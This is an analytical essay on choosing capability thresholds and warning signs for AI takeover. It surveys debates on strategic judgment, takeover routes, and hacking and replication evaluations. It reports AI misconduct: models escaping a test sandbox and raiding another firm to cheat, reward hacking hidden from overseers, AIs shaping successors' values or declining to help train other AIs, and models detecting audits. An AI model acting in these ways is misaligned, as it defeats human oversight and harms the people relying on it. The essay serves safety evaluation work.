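# Choosing warning signs for AI takeover when it is unclear whether takeover needs skills that cannot be checked

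## The disagreement and the terms needed to follow it

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. Several government institutes and the companies that build the most capable AI models test new models for abilities that could make takeover possible, so that someone can restrict a model or halt its development in time. The tests are much better for some abilities than for others. A tester can find out in an afternoon whether a model can break into a piece of software, but nobody has a good way to find out whether it could outmaneuver a government over five years. Researchers also disagree about which of these abilities takeover depends on. Testers must therefore decide what to measure, and what score should cause alarm, without knowing whether the abilities they can measure well are the ones takeover requires.

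The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large international panel, says that experts do not agree on the combination or level of abilities required. The candidates it lists include an AI's ability to copy itself to new computers, evade oversight, persuade people, and infer what they believe. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) collects the properties that published scenarios emphasize and arrives at a similar mix. Such lists combine skills that testers routinely measure with skills that hardly anyone can measure.

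### Terms

The *International AI Safety Report* uses a broader term, loss of control, for situations where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, described an example of takeover in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). In his example, AI systems that already do most research and operate a robot army begin acting together. The only adequate response would be to shut down the chips they run on, but by then the systems are everywhere. For something like this to happen, the systems would need both the ability and the inclination to act this way, and people would need to have given them the access.

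A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do when it has a serious chance to succeed. In one evaluation from *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), the model writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. An automated grader then compiles the exploit and runs it against the target program.

Testers give a model a "serious chance" through *elicitation*, the prompting, tools, computing power and training they use to bring out its full ability. Greenblatt gives an example in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026), where SWE means software engineering. When he tried to automate safety research with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the model kept skipping large parts of the work. Better prompts and a program that coordinated the model's efforts got around much of the problem,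 so a tester who had stopped at the first attempt would have underrated the model.

The ability of interest is often too dangerous or too slow to test whole, so testers use a *proxy*, a measurable substitute. *A Behavioural Framework* estimates a model's ability to self-replicate by combining its success rates on separate sub-tasks that could make up the process. Another common proxy is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. According to the forum post *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), by an employee of the testing organization METR, the leading model in January 2026 succeeded about half the time on METR's software tasks that would take a human engineer around five hours.

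A *threshold* is a capability level, set in advance, at which a developer or government must act. AI companies began publishing policies with such levels in late 2023, mostly without explaining how they had chosen them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tried to supply the reasoning. Each of his "tripwires" belongs to a commitment of the form "if a model can do X, protections Y must be in place," with development delayed if they are not. One of them is AI that can do all the work of the main research teams at a top AI company for a similar total cost. His six candidates cover weapons, hacking, persuasion and AI research. Planning, coordination and evasion of oversight, which come closest to strategic judgment, appear only in a closing list of further possibilities. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial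 interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

A *warning sign* is a test result or event meant to show that a threshold is near while there is still time to act. For manipulation, Karnofsky suggests watching for AI making professional persuasion far cheaper, measured for instance by the cost of changing one vote. That would be a reason to worry about AI that could persuade a company's own staff to switch off its safeguards.

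### Checkability

A skill is checkable when someone can verify its results quickly and cheaply, and uncheckable when verification is slow, costly or open to dispute. Most skills fall somewhere between. Five tasks give an idea of the range:

| Task | What settles whether it worked | Time and cost of checking | Chance to try again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program with unit tests (small automatic checks of its parts) | The tests pass or fail | Seconds, almost free | Unlimited |
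| A working exploit | It breaks into a copy of the target or it does not | Minutes, cheap | Unlimited, on fresh copies |
| An experiment in training an AI model | A measured score for the trained model | Hours for a small model; a long wait and a huge bill for the largest | Many small runs, few large ones |
| A business strategy | Profits and market position, mixed with luck | Years | Rarely, and never in the same market |
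| A political coalition | Whether it holds and delivers, which observers dispute | Years | Almost none: the people involved remember |

The training experiment is hard to classify because such experiments cover much of the range from easy to hard to check. Greenblatt told Dwarkesh that AI research is on the whole "pretty verifiable," since a researcher can see a score improve partway to the goal. He said the least verifiable part is making decisions about the largest experiments, where a company gets only a few tries. Business strategy can be partly checked too, because a plan that contains forecasts becomes easier to judge after six months, when some of them have come true or failed.

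Checkability affects how fast AI improves at a skill because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model repeatedly attempts a task, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* that the task must allow a fresh start after each attempt, a great many attempts, and an automatic reward. Writing a program that can be unit-tested meets all three conditions, and so does developing an exploit if a copy of the target is available. Building a coalition meets none of them, so a model's skill at it has to come from imitation or from *transfer*, which is improvement in one skill from training on another.

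Greenblatt adds a second reason, which applies after training. If a model can easily check its own work, it can write tests and keep correcting its program until the tests pass, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result. In the Redwood Research post, he estimated that the time horizon at 50% success was about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of about four. He also thought that "taste" and "judgment," by which he meant making good decisions in cases that are not straightforward, were improving substantially more slowly than the general ability to act independently.

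The forum post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* calls the explanation from training rewards standard, but it may be incomplete. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* replied that the very long tasks in question are also easy to split into pieces and hand to many workers who know little about the whole. If this helps explain the AIs' success, they could still do badly on a perfectly checkable task because it is hard to split. The distinction matters for strategy, which is hard both to check and to split.

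### Two views and a third possibility

On the *narrow-skill view*, very strong checkable skills are enough for takeover. AI that far outclassed people at AI research, chip design, building factories and operating robots would have little need for political persuasion, because it would be building and running most of the physical economy and people would understand little of what it was doing. Greenblatt defends a version of this view. He told Dwarkesh that AI good enough at research and development could radically transform the world "even if they're not that good at playing politics." He called the resulting situation dangerous, which is weaker than saying that takeover must follow. This argument is his fallback, since he mainly expects AI trained on a wide variety of tasks to become fairly good at politics and business too.

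Holders of the *judgment view* can accept all the technical progress. They think takeover also requires *strategic judgment* at or above the level of capable human groups. Strategic judgment is the ability to make good choices over long periods against people who respond. The forum post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* takes this view. It uses the best groups of humans as its standard and focuses on the skills of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen: predicting what people will do, building coalitions, gathering resources over years and changing plans as circumstances change. Its pseudonymous author expects existential risk from AI "no sooner than" the arrival of agents with human-level ability in these skills, but soon after it, and admits that this milestone is vague.

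Barak and Edelman hold the judgment view but are much less worried. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), they separate work that others can evaluate on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design, from strategy, which nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. Like the forum author, they think loss of control would require AI that is good at strategy, but they doubt that such AI would have much of an advantage. They argue that the world is chaotic enough that extra intelligence soon stops improving long-range plans, and that the humans on the other side would have AI engineers and advisers of their own. Their prediction that AI would surpass people in software engineering and hacking fits what has happened since, but that is little evidence for their claim about strategy, which concerns abilities that remain hard to measure.

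Alternatively, judgment alone may be enough for a takeover. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* points out that an AI that cannot solve a Rubik's Cube can pay or persuade someone who can. The same goes for an AI that cannot write an exploit, and it might not need to break into anything if people hand over power. RAND's *AI as Strategist* describes a scenario in which national leaders have handed strategic decisions to AI models and are afraid to take back control while competing with other countries' AI. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a slower version in which authority passes to AI systems and human influence erodes until there is no realistic way to restore it. They add that delegation alone does not prove that people have lost control, since they may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system.

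This possibility faces a practical objection. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that AI can produce propaganda in bulk but that political influence also requires an audience and access to platforms. An AI that was a brilliant strategist but had neither would have to acquire them first, though one that millions of people already consult would have less to acquire.

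### Why the answer changes the tests

Suppose a developer sets its warning threshold at a model breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. If the narrow-skill view is right, a model might reach that threshold at about the moment it becomes dangerous, and the developer would have to act at once. If takeover also needs judgment, and judgment improves more slowly, a model could reach the threshold years before it becomes dangerous, and the developer would take burdensome precautions too early. If judgment alone is enough, a model that is mediocre at hacking could gain power through the people who trust it, perhaps without ever reaching the threshold.

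The published facts about one incident fit two very different readings. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. According to CSIS, they exploited a previously unknown flaw, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. Someone with the narrow-skill view would conclude that the models already had most of the technical skills needed for an escape. Someone with the judgment view would point out that the models used their access to collect test answers, and would see no sign of a plan for holding on to power against people trying to stop them.

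Transfer could narrow this gap. If training on checkable tasks raised strategic judgment at a steady and known rate, a tester could use a hacking score to estimate judgment and worry less about which view is right. Greenblatt wrote in the Redwood Research post that taste did not seem to generalize well from one domain to another, but in the later interview he expected "pretty good transfer" from training on a wide enough variety of tasks. Even if the later statement is correct, a developer may be unable to tell whether the transfer has taken place because, as Dwarkesh pointed out, running a business or negotiating a trade deal does not fit inside a simulated test environment.

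## Listing the skills that each route to takeover needs

A tester who cannot settle the disagreement can break it into smaller ones. The first step is to list several ways takeover might happen and the skills an AI would need for each, then mark each skill as checkable, partly checkable or uncheckable. The table does this for five routes, in general terms. Its last column lists what people would have to provide or fail to stop, since no route depends on the AI's skill alone.

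| Route | Checkable skills | Partly checkable skills | Uncheckable skills | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass hacking and spread across computers | Finding and exploiting software flaws; copying itself to new machines | Surviving while defenders respond | Turning control of computers into lasting control of institutions | Badly defended machines and a slow cleanup |
| AI-run research leading to industrial or military superiority | Small AI experiments; much of software and chip design | The largest training runs; building factories; operating robots in new settings | Using the advantage against governments that respond (researchers disagree about whether the route needs this) | Money, land, permits and control of production |
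| Misuse of a developer's own systems | Writing code; running training jobs | Getting past the company's monitoring; altering the next model unnoticed | Choosing when to act; keeping a plan secret for months | Broad access inside the company |
| Persuasion or political manoeuvre | Producing text and video in bulk | Changing one person's mind in a conversation | Building coalitions; planning over years; adapting to opponents | An audience, or officials who defer to AI advice |
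| Careless AI-run development | Fast AI research on measurable goals | Noticing when a model has cheated | Foreseeing what a new training method will produce (here the danger comes from lacking the skill) | Willingness to let AI build its successors with little checking |

Some of these marks could go in a different column. Persuading one person is marked as partly checkable because a researcher can ask for the person's opinion before and after a conversation, but it takes much longer to find out whether the change lasts or affects what the person does.

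A route opens only when the AI has every skill the route requires, so the last skill it acquires determines when the route opens. The uncheckable column lists skills that may be required, but an AI might manage without some of them if it could hire someone who has the skill, or if people gave it what it would have used the skill to get. The entry in the research row is the hardest to classify.

### Whether AI that excels at research also needs politics

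Greenblatt and his interviewer, Dwarkesh, argued about that entry in August 2026. Dwarkesh noted that researchers had to try OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before they learned that it was disappointing. He imagined GPT-8 designing its own successor and asked how it would find out whether the successor could run a company or compete in Texas politics. AI-run development might keep improving everything it could measure and get no feedback on the rest. He also doubted that there was enough material to train models in what Henry Kissinger or Steve Jobs knew how to do, whereas companies had made models good at coding partly by paying experts to turn their knowledge into training tasks.

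Greenblatt answered that training tasks already differ from real use, and that what models learn in training carries over well enough to cover much of the difference. A developer could train a model on a huge variety of tasks that require it to work out an unfamiliar situation with limited resources. The model would then learn a new job on the spot, with little stored knowledge of it. He compared this to how models now read large software projects. In an hour, a model may understand a project about as well as a person would after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. Developers could also watch a model handle unfamiliar real-world tasks for a few days and extrapolate to longer ones. He also found it hard to name a field where work is difficult to check and models had not improved a great deal since GPT-4.

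Dwarkesh's premise that nobody can simulate a trade negotiation seems right, and Greenblatt did not contest it. The conclusion that AI will therefore stay bad at negotiating depends on how well skills transfer from other domains, and both men mostly reported impressions about that. Ruthenis, in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, goes further than Dwarkesh. He argues that abilities trained with verifiable rewards do not generalize to other domains and that such training may even weaken more general abilities. If so, it would not help much that AI research is checkable, because the trained model would improve other models only in the ways researchers already do. Ruthenis does not support this argument with measurements, and it fits poorly with the broad improvement Greenblatt described, although some of that improvement may have come from other kinds of training.

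Greenblatt's reply has weak points too. Doing well in the first week of a negotiation is poor evidence of doing well in the third year, when the other side has learned how its opponent behaves. Improvement since GPT-4 also starts from a low base, and Greenblatt himself said that a model could be far better than GPT-4 at some part of a job and still be significantly worse than a typical professional.

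Greenblatt's fallback, if transfer fails, is that AI good enough at research and industry could take over without political skill. The machines would build more machines and far more computing power, which he calls an industrial explosion. Dwarkesh compared this to someone who travels back to the 18th century knowing how to build steamships, telegraphs and machine guns, and who would not need to understand Parliament. Greenblatt said that was basically right.

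The fallback needs more than checkable skills. Designing a chip is largely checkable, but a chip factory costs billions and takes years to build, so an AI would get few attempts at building one. Companies and governments would also have to let the AI build and operate all this. They might well do so without being persuaded, because they want the products. Their permission would replace the political skill that other routes need, but people could withdraw it as long as they still understood what they had permitted.

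The time traveler story also assumes someone who wants power and knows what to do with a machine gun. AIs running an enormous network of factories could keep serving the people who commissioned it. To take control, they would need a reason to act together and some sense of when to do so. Greenblatt therefore makes a good case that AI could, without being good at politics, reach a position from which takeover would be easy. The judgment still needed from there might be slight, perhaps only recognizing that nobody could stop it, which is much less than the judgment view demands.

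Dwarkesh thought that even this assumed too much, because he could not see why AIs trained to work for different companies would join one uprising. Greenblatt replied that models inherit traits from earlier models, because developers train new ones partly on the output of old ones. He gave the example of Google DeepMind's models, which kept describing themselves as failures. The company traced this to inherited training data, and the habit persisted after staff had filtered out every visible example. This is decent evidence that traits can spread unnoticed within one company's models, but weaker evidence that rival companies' models would cooperate. For that, Greenblatt relied on speculation about AIs sharing memories that people cannot read. Across all scenarios, he put the probability of takeover by 2040 at around 35 or 40%. Dwarkesh ended the interview more willing to believe that AI could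 greatly speed up AI research, but still not persuaded that takeover was very likely.

### Strategically superhuman agents

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, posted by the LessWrong user benwr in early 2025, focuses on strategic skill. benwr wanted to identify the point at which humanity has "lost the game," and thought that the usual milestones, such as artificial general intelligence, don't specify which abilities matter. The post proposes a different milestone, the strategically superhuman agent, meaning one that outdoes the best human groups at strategy. Once such agents exist, benwr argues, people are safe only if the agents' goals are compatible with human interests or if people can accurately model and enforce limits on what the agents can do. Otherwise humans become "more like pawns than players," and lose the resources they need to survive once machines can replace their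 physical labor.

benwr's claim that existential risk comes no sooner than human-level strategic ability is a claim about order, so it would be very useful to testers if it were true. They could treat everything before that point as a period of lesser danger. The post also considers whether AI could improve itself rapidly and still miss this milestone. A very fast research loop would have to learn about people almost entirely without dealing with them during training, and that might not be enough. benwr thinks this is possible in principle but implausible, and so is closer to Greenblatt than to Dwarkesh on transfer.

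One commenter pointed out that if AI is compared with the best human groups using the best AI tools, the standard keeps rising, and AI might become arbitrarily powerful without ever meeting it. benwr accepted this and agreed that keeping human groups ahead would be one solution. It was not benwr's main hope, because AI systems could adopt most of the things that make people more capable, except changes to people themselves, such as brain implants.

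A commenter, who wrote the related post, objected that a strategically gifted agent on a laptop with little money could not do much, and that its advantage over people with AI tools would probably be small at first. benwr answered that the definition already covers this, because an agent counts as strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to act on the level of the most capable human groups. The commenter was still unsure that the best human groups are all that powerful without resources, but agreed that such an AI with $10 billion could do a fair amount of damage.

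With that answer the definition holds, but it becomes much less useful as a warning. If strategic ability includes money, access and position, then an AI agent that takes over has outdone the best human groups almost by definition, and the claim about order is close to a truism. If it means only skill at planning and handling people, the claim is substantive, but Greenblatt's research route is a possible counterexample that the post does not rule out. The exchange also shows that a laboratory score for strategy is not enough to tell whether a model has reached the milestone, because the same model might fall short in a test and reach it after a company gives it a budget and authority over staff.

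### The least capable AI that could do it

Some discussions of takeover ask about the *minimum viable takeover AI*, the least capable system that could succeed. Like today's models, it might be below human level at many mental tasks, far above it at a few, and prone to odd failures. An average across skills would hide these strengths, so the only way to tell whether they were enough would be to compare them with each row of the table.

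A system like this might also act early. If it expects further training to change its goals, or its developer to replace it with a newer model, it could lose its chance by waiting for better odds. It might also misjudge its odds, since a system with barely enough of the other skills won't necessarily have good judgment. Both possibilities make a failed attempt more likely, and a failed attempt could do serious harm and also warn people what to expect.

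However, an AI with barely enough skill to take over might not try. A system with a real chance of defeating everyone who opposed it would probably be a competent planner, and so might wait. An AI with modest aims might also do better by bargaining, or simply by doing its work, if takeover is difficult and failure would leave it worse off. Arguments that almost any goal would lead an AI to seize power tend to rest on the assumption that seizing power would be easy. It would not be easy for an AI with close to the minimum skills, so the incentive to try is much less clear in that case.

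In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned of a scenario that depends mostly on checkable skills. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discusses the swarm of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

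Taking over the internet in this sense is not takeover as defined here. People might clear the machines, at great cost, and Amodei did not say that they would lose control for good, though he expected the damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without adequate safeguards. The scenario covers the first two columns of the hacking row and leaves open what the swarm would do next. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report* found that current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable loss of control. Both assessments could be right, since an AI might be able to control many computers for a while without being able to keep power over their owners.

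Eight months earlier, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) described a much more capable AI. He worries about civilization as a whole once a model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do any job a person can do remotely, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Its skills include directing people as well as writing code. Fortune (2026) quoted his view that such a "country" of AIs would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. A warning sign chosen for the AI in the January essay might not detect the swarm in the September essay, which could do enormous damage with far fewer skills.

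### What a sceptic disputes

Much of the case against takeover scenarios concerns skills that tests measure poorly. Scenarios often go from "the AI is very intelligent" to "the AI has a new weapon" or "the AI has an army of supporters" with little explanation of the steps between, and a sceptic can fairly ask how the AI managed them.

The sceptic points out that intelligence is only one input to research, which also needs instruments, data and time for experiments. Many more people do research now than in the mid-20th century, without an obviously matching increase in the rate of discovery. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to large-scale production. An AI that wanted a new weapon would need materials, precision factories and repeated tests, and would have to hide all of this from the people who could shut it down.

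This objection has weakened for work that is mostly computation. Dwarkesh came to take rapid self-improvement seriously partly because of AI's recent results in mathematics, and Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The objection still applies to physical construction. A project that takes fifteen years is a serious obstacle to an AI working in secret, but the delay protects people much less if they order the factories themselves and ask AI to run them.

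The sceptic questions how an AI would become skilled at persuasion. People learn to handle other people through years of contact, and many intelligent people never become good at it. Political leaders have also relied on personal presence and a record of achievement, which an AI on a screen may struggle to match. It could work through a human representative, but then it would depend on that person's loyalty. It could pay people, but governments can freeze accounts. These are good reasons to doubt that an AI could start with nothing and gain power through persuasion, but they apply less to an AI that officials already consult every day.

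Dwarkesh was also sceptical because he expected smaller disasters, which cost billions of dollars or killed people, before any AI could take over the world. He thought that if an AI had killed a thousand people to raise a company's quarterly profits, society would surely stop and fix the problem. Greenblatt agreed that such warnings were plausible but was less sure of the response, because the United States and China might each fear falling behind, and developers might train away the visible incidents without fixing their cause. Such warnings would give some protection against every route to takeover that involves public failures. They would give less protection against an AI that alters its successor inside a company, where the first serious failure might go unrecognised.

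### When poor judgment makes matters worse

An AI working inside a developer could change its successor on purpose or by accident. In the interview, Greenblatt described a deliberate route in which AIs that help train the next model give it values they have chosen, and those values persist. This would require fewer AIs to cooperate than a worldwide uprising, because only those doing the training would need to take part. AIs could also gain leverage by refusing to help with training. Greenblatt said that in one evaluation, Claude had often declined to help train other AIs with properties different from its own. A company with plenty of human staff could work around such refusals, but one that had automated most of its research might find it harder.

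The accidental version, which Greenblatt called the "sloppocalypse," doesn't require AIs to plot. AIs run most of a company's research. They are superb at the parts with quick feedback, fairly good at the parts with slower feedback, and poor at the parts of safety work that are subtle and hard to check, such as foreseeing what a new training method will do to a later model. Greenblatt doubted that all the human staff at AI companies are good at this either, and thought it much easier to hire someone who can improve a training process than someone who can think carefully about the risks it creates. The research still goes quickly because most of what makes models more capable is easy to measure.

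The problem grows through reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score instead of doing the task. Developers catch some of the cheating and train against it, but training rewards whatever they miss, and they miss more as the work gets harder for people to understand. A model may learn to cheat only when nobody will find out. Incidents become less frequent, but the worst ones become more serious. Meanwhile, the AIs in charge of training the next model are also inclined to make problems look solved. Each generation inherits the previous one's mistakes, and competition discourages anyone from pausing to investigate.

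Dwarkesh asked why punishing the cheating that developers catch would not teach models honesty, as it mostly does with children. He also pointed to Anthropic's audits, in which models became less willing to misbehave, though not steadily, as the company did more reinforcement learning. Greenblatt agreed that punishment teaches some honesty and that better audit results are evidence of improvement, but he gave the results limited weight because the models can probably tell that most of the audits are tests. He said the outcome depends on whether the honesty that developers teach outweighs the cheating they reward by mistake, and nobody yet knows how to measure this.

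On the other routes, strategic judgment helps an AI take over, so a low score is at least mildly good news. On the careless-development route, the relevant AI is the one building the next model, and better judgment would help it notice that something was going wrong. The worst builder is an AI that is very good at research but poor at foreseeing consequences, because it produces powerful successors faster than anyone can understand them. The builder doesn't have to outwit a government itself, since its successor might be able to, or might already be running so much of the economy that it hardly needed to.

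A defender of the judgment view can accept all of this and still hold that the successor would need strategic judgment for the final step. But a test of the current model would come too early to detect the successor's judgment, and a test of the successor might come after the company could no longer interpret the results. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, emphasizes the building process for a similar reason. He argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human involvement.

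Good judgment in the builder would not be enough either. It makes an AI with bad aims more dangerous on the other four routes. Even careful, well-meaning AIs might report that they could not make their successors safe in the time available. Greenblatt noted that they would then need governments or companies to slow AI development. He also worried that developers would mistake such a report for a quirk of training and train the AIs to be more optimistic. For this route, a tester should keep the scores for research speed and foresight separate, because a combined score could look reassuring even when the gap between them was at its widest.

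## Testing the checkable skills: hacking, replication, coding and AI research

Every route in the table except persuasion depends partly on hacking, self-replication, coding or AI research. Testers can score these skills fairly quickly, so most of the good evidence is about them. Each test represents one step in a route. A model that passes could complete that step under test conditions, which are usually easier than real ones.

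### Hacking

In an exploit test, the model usually gets a description of a real flaw and has to write an exploit for it. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards points for up to 16 degrees of control over the target. ExploitGym has 898 flaws and gives credit only for complete control, which the model proves by reading a secret string. A second AI then judges whether the model gained control through the assigned flaw. Such checks are necessary because models can cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

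Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, combines these and about a dozen other benchmarks into one index. On this index, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they used results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests.

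An attacker also has to find a flaw before exploiting it, and Mythos Preview's improvement at finding flaws was much less clear. Models already scored near the maximum on every public benchmark for this skill, so Epoch AI looked at what happened when companies used the model. Across 21 organizations, published records of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so people were also searching much harder than before. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners over their code, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mostly saved people time by raising fewer false alarms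 and judging better which flaws were serious. A tester who relied on the count of published flaws would have overestimated the gain in ability, because some of the increase came from extra spending.

Exploit benchmarks have since become less informative too. According to Goryachev's personal website, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from the previous model's 78.5%.

A *cyber range* is a larger test, a simulated company network that the model must take over from start to finish. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, so AISI can score a partial attack by counting the steps completed. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had deliberately built a route through it for an attacker.

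AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger defenses and no planted route. The models began with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of its research section. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two had done so by December. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). To get in, the models formed hypotheses about the defenses, designed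 experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The range's machines had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for an intruder. One of Windows' stronger defenses was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The range also lacked the cloud services that most real companies rely on. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, "perhaps likely," that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

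Harder tests still exist. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes testing the model on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges labeled Easy, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any labeled Elite. The labels are evidently a rough guide to difficulty, since GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

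These tests are a proxy for the first step of the mass-hacking route, in which an AI gains control of other people's computers. The evidence for that step is strong, and OpenAI had already conceded in August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out critical abilities in Astra. The tests provide little evidence about the next step, surviving while defenders respond, because Zero Energy did not respond. The models' experiments on the range were a kind of research, but the target did not adapt and gave quick feedback.

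### Replication

To run outside its developer's control, a model has to obtain computing power, copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to the new machines, and keep the copy running. A full test would mean letting a model escape, so testers try each step separately. AISI introduced RepliBench in April 2025 to detect early signs of this ability. Its tasks include getting money or an account with a cloud provider, moving weights off a protected server, and setting up a copy that lasts.

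The best models of early 2025 could set up rented cloud machines and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass the identity checks some providers require and to build a copy that would keep running for long. Models have since become much better at the parts of replication that overlap with hacking. A model that can take over Zero Energy could presumably copy files out of many company networks, and the July incident at OpenAI showed that models can get out of an isolated test environment.

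AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, released in March 2026, directly tests whether an agent can break out of a container, the sealed-off software environment in which it runs. In a separate trial, AISI ran an agent in a sandbox on its own research platform, with some countermeasures in place. The agent worked out which organization it was in, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An escaping model would need information like this to decide where to go.

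Current models can therefore probably copy themselves when security is weak. They have some of the skills needed to obtain computing power, since they may be able to operate the machines but still have trouble with identity checks and payment. The evidence is weakest for persistence, because a test that lasts hours cannot show whether a copy would survive for weeks while a cloud provider's security staff look for it.

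Combining the parts into one estimate is difficult because repeated attempts in the real world are not independent. A defender who catches the first attempt may close the same gap everywhere, and a provider's identity check may block every attempt. If an AI succeeded at each of four stages 80% of the time, independently, it would complete the whole process about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). With ten independent attempts, it would almost certainly succeed at least once. The real chance of at least one success in ten attempts could lie anywhere between 41% and near certainty, and only a test with defenders would narrow the range.

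The copying stage is no obstacle for openly released models, because anyone can download their weights. AISI found that the best of these models trailed the leading closed models at hacking by 4 to 7 months. An open model would still need somewhere to run, and the largest models need many specialized chips, which are expensive and hard to use for long without somebody noticing the charges.

Replication matters because it would turn a single break-in into a lasting presence. On the mass-hacking route, once the AI has replicated, switching off the developer's computers no longer stops it. But even a model that passed every replication task would have shown only that it could continue to exist, and the owners of the machines could still act against it.

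### Coding

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of coding ability. METR computes it in five steps:

1. METR collects a large set of tasks, mostly in software, with results that a program can check.
2. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they take. This human time is the "length" of a task.
3. The model attempts each task, usually several times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
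5. METR finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve gives the chance of success as P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If k were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, and 90% of the time on tasks a ninth as long. A model can therefore have a long horizon at 50% but a short one at the reliability that an employer, or an AI that must avoid getting caught, would need.

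AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, for which h was 4 hours and 50 minutes. This figure measures how difficult the tasks are by how long they take humans, not how long the model works. AISI calculates that the length of task that leading models complete at 80% reliability on METR's tests has doubled about every four months since late 2024, which is roughly eightfold growth in a year.

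AISI uses the same method for hacking, but it has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. Its longest task is 12 hours, and only six are eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI had limited how much text the model could process. Without any failures on long tasks, the data don't determine the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to 80%, let alone 50%. When AISI removed the limit, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a horizon.

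METR has run into a similar limit. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended the earlier work with updated measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

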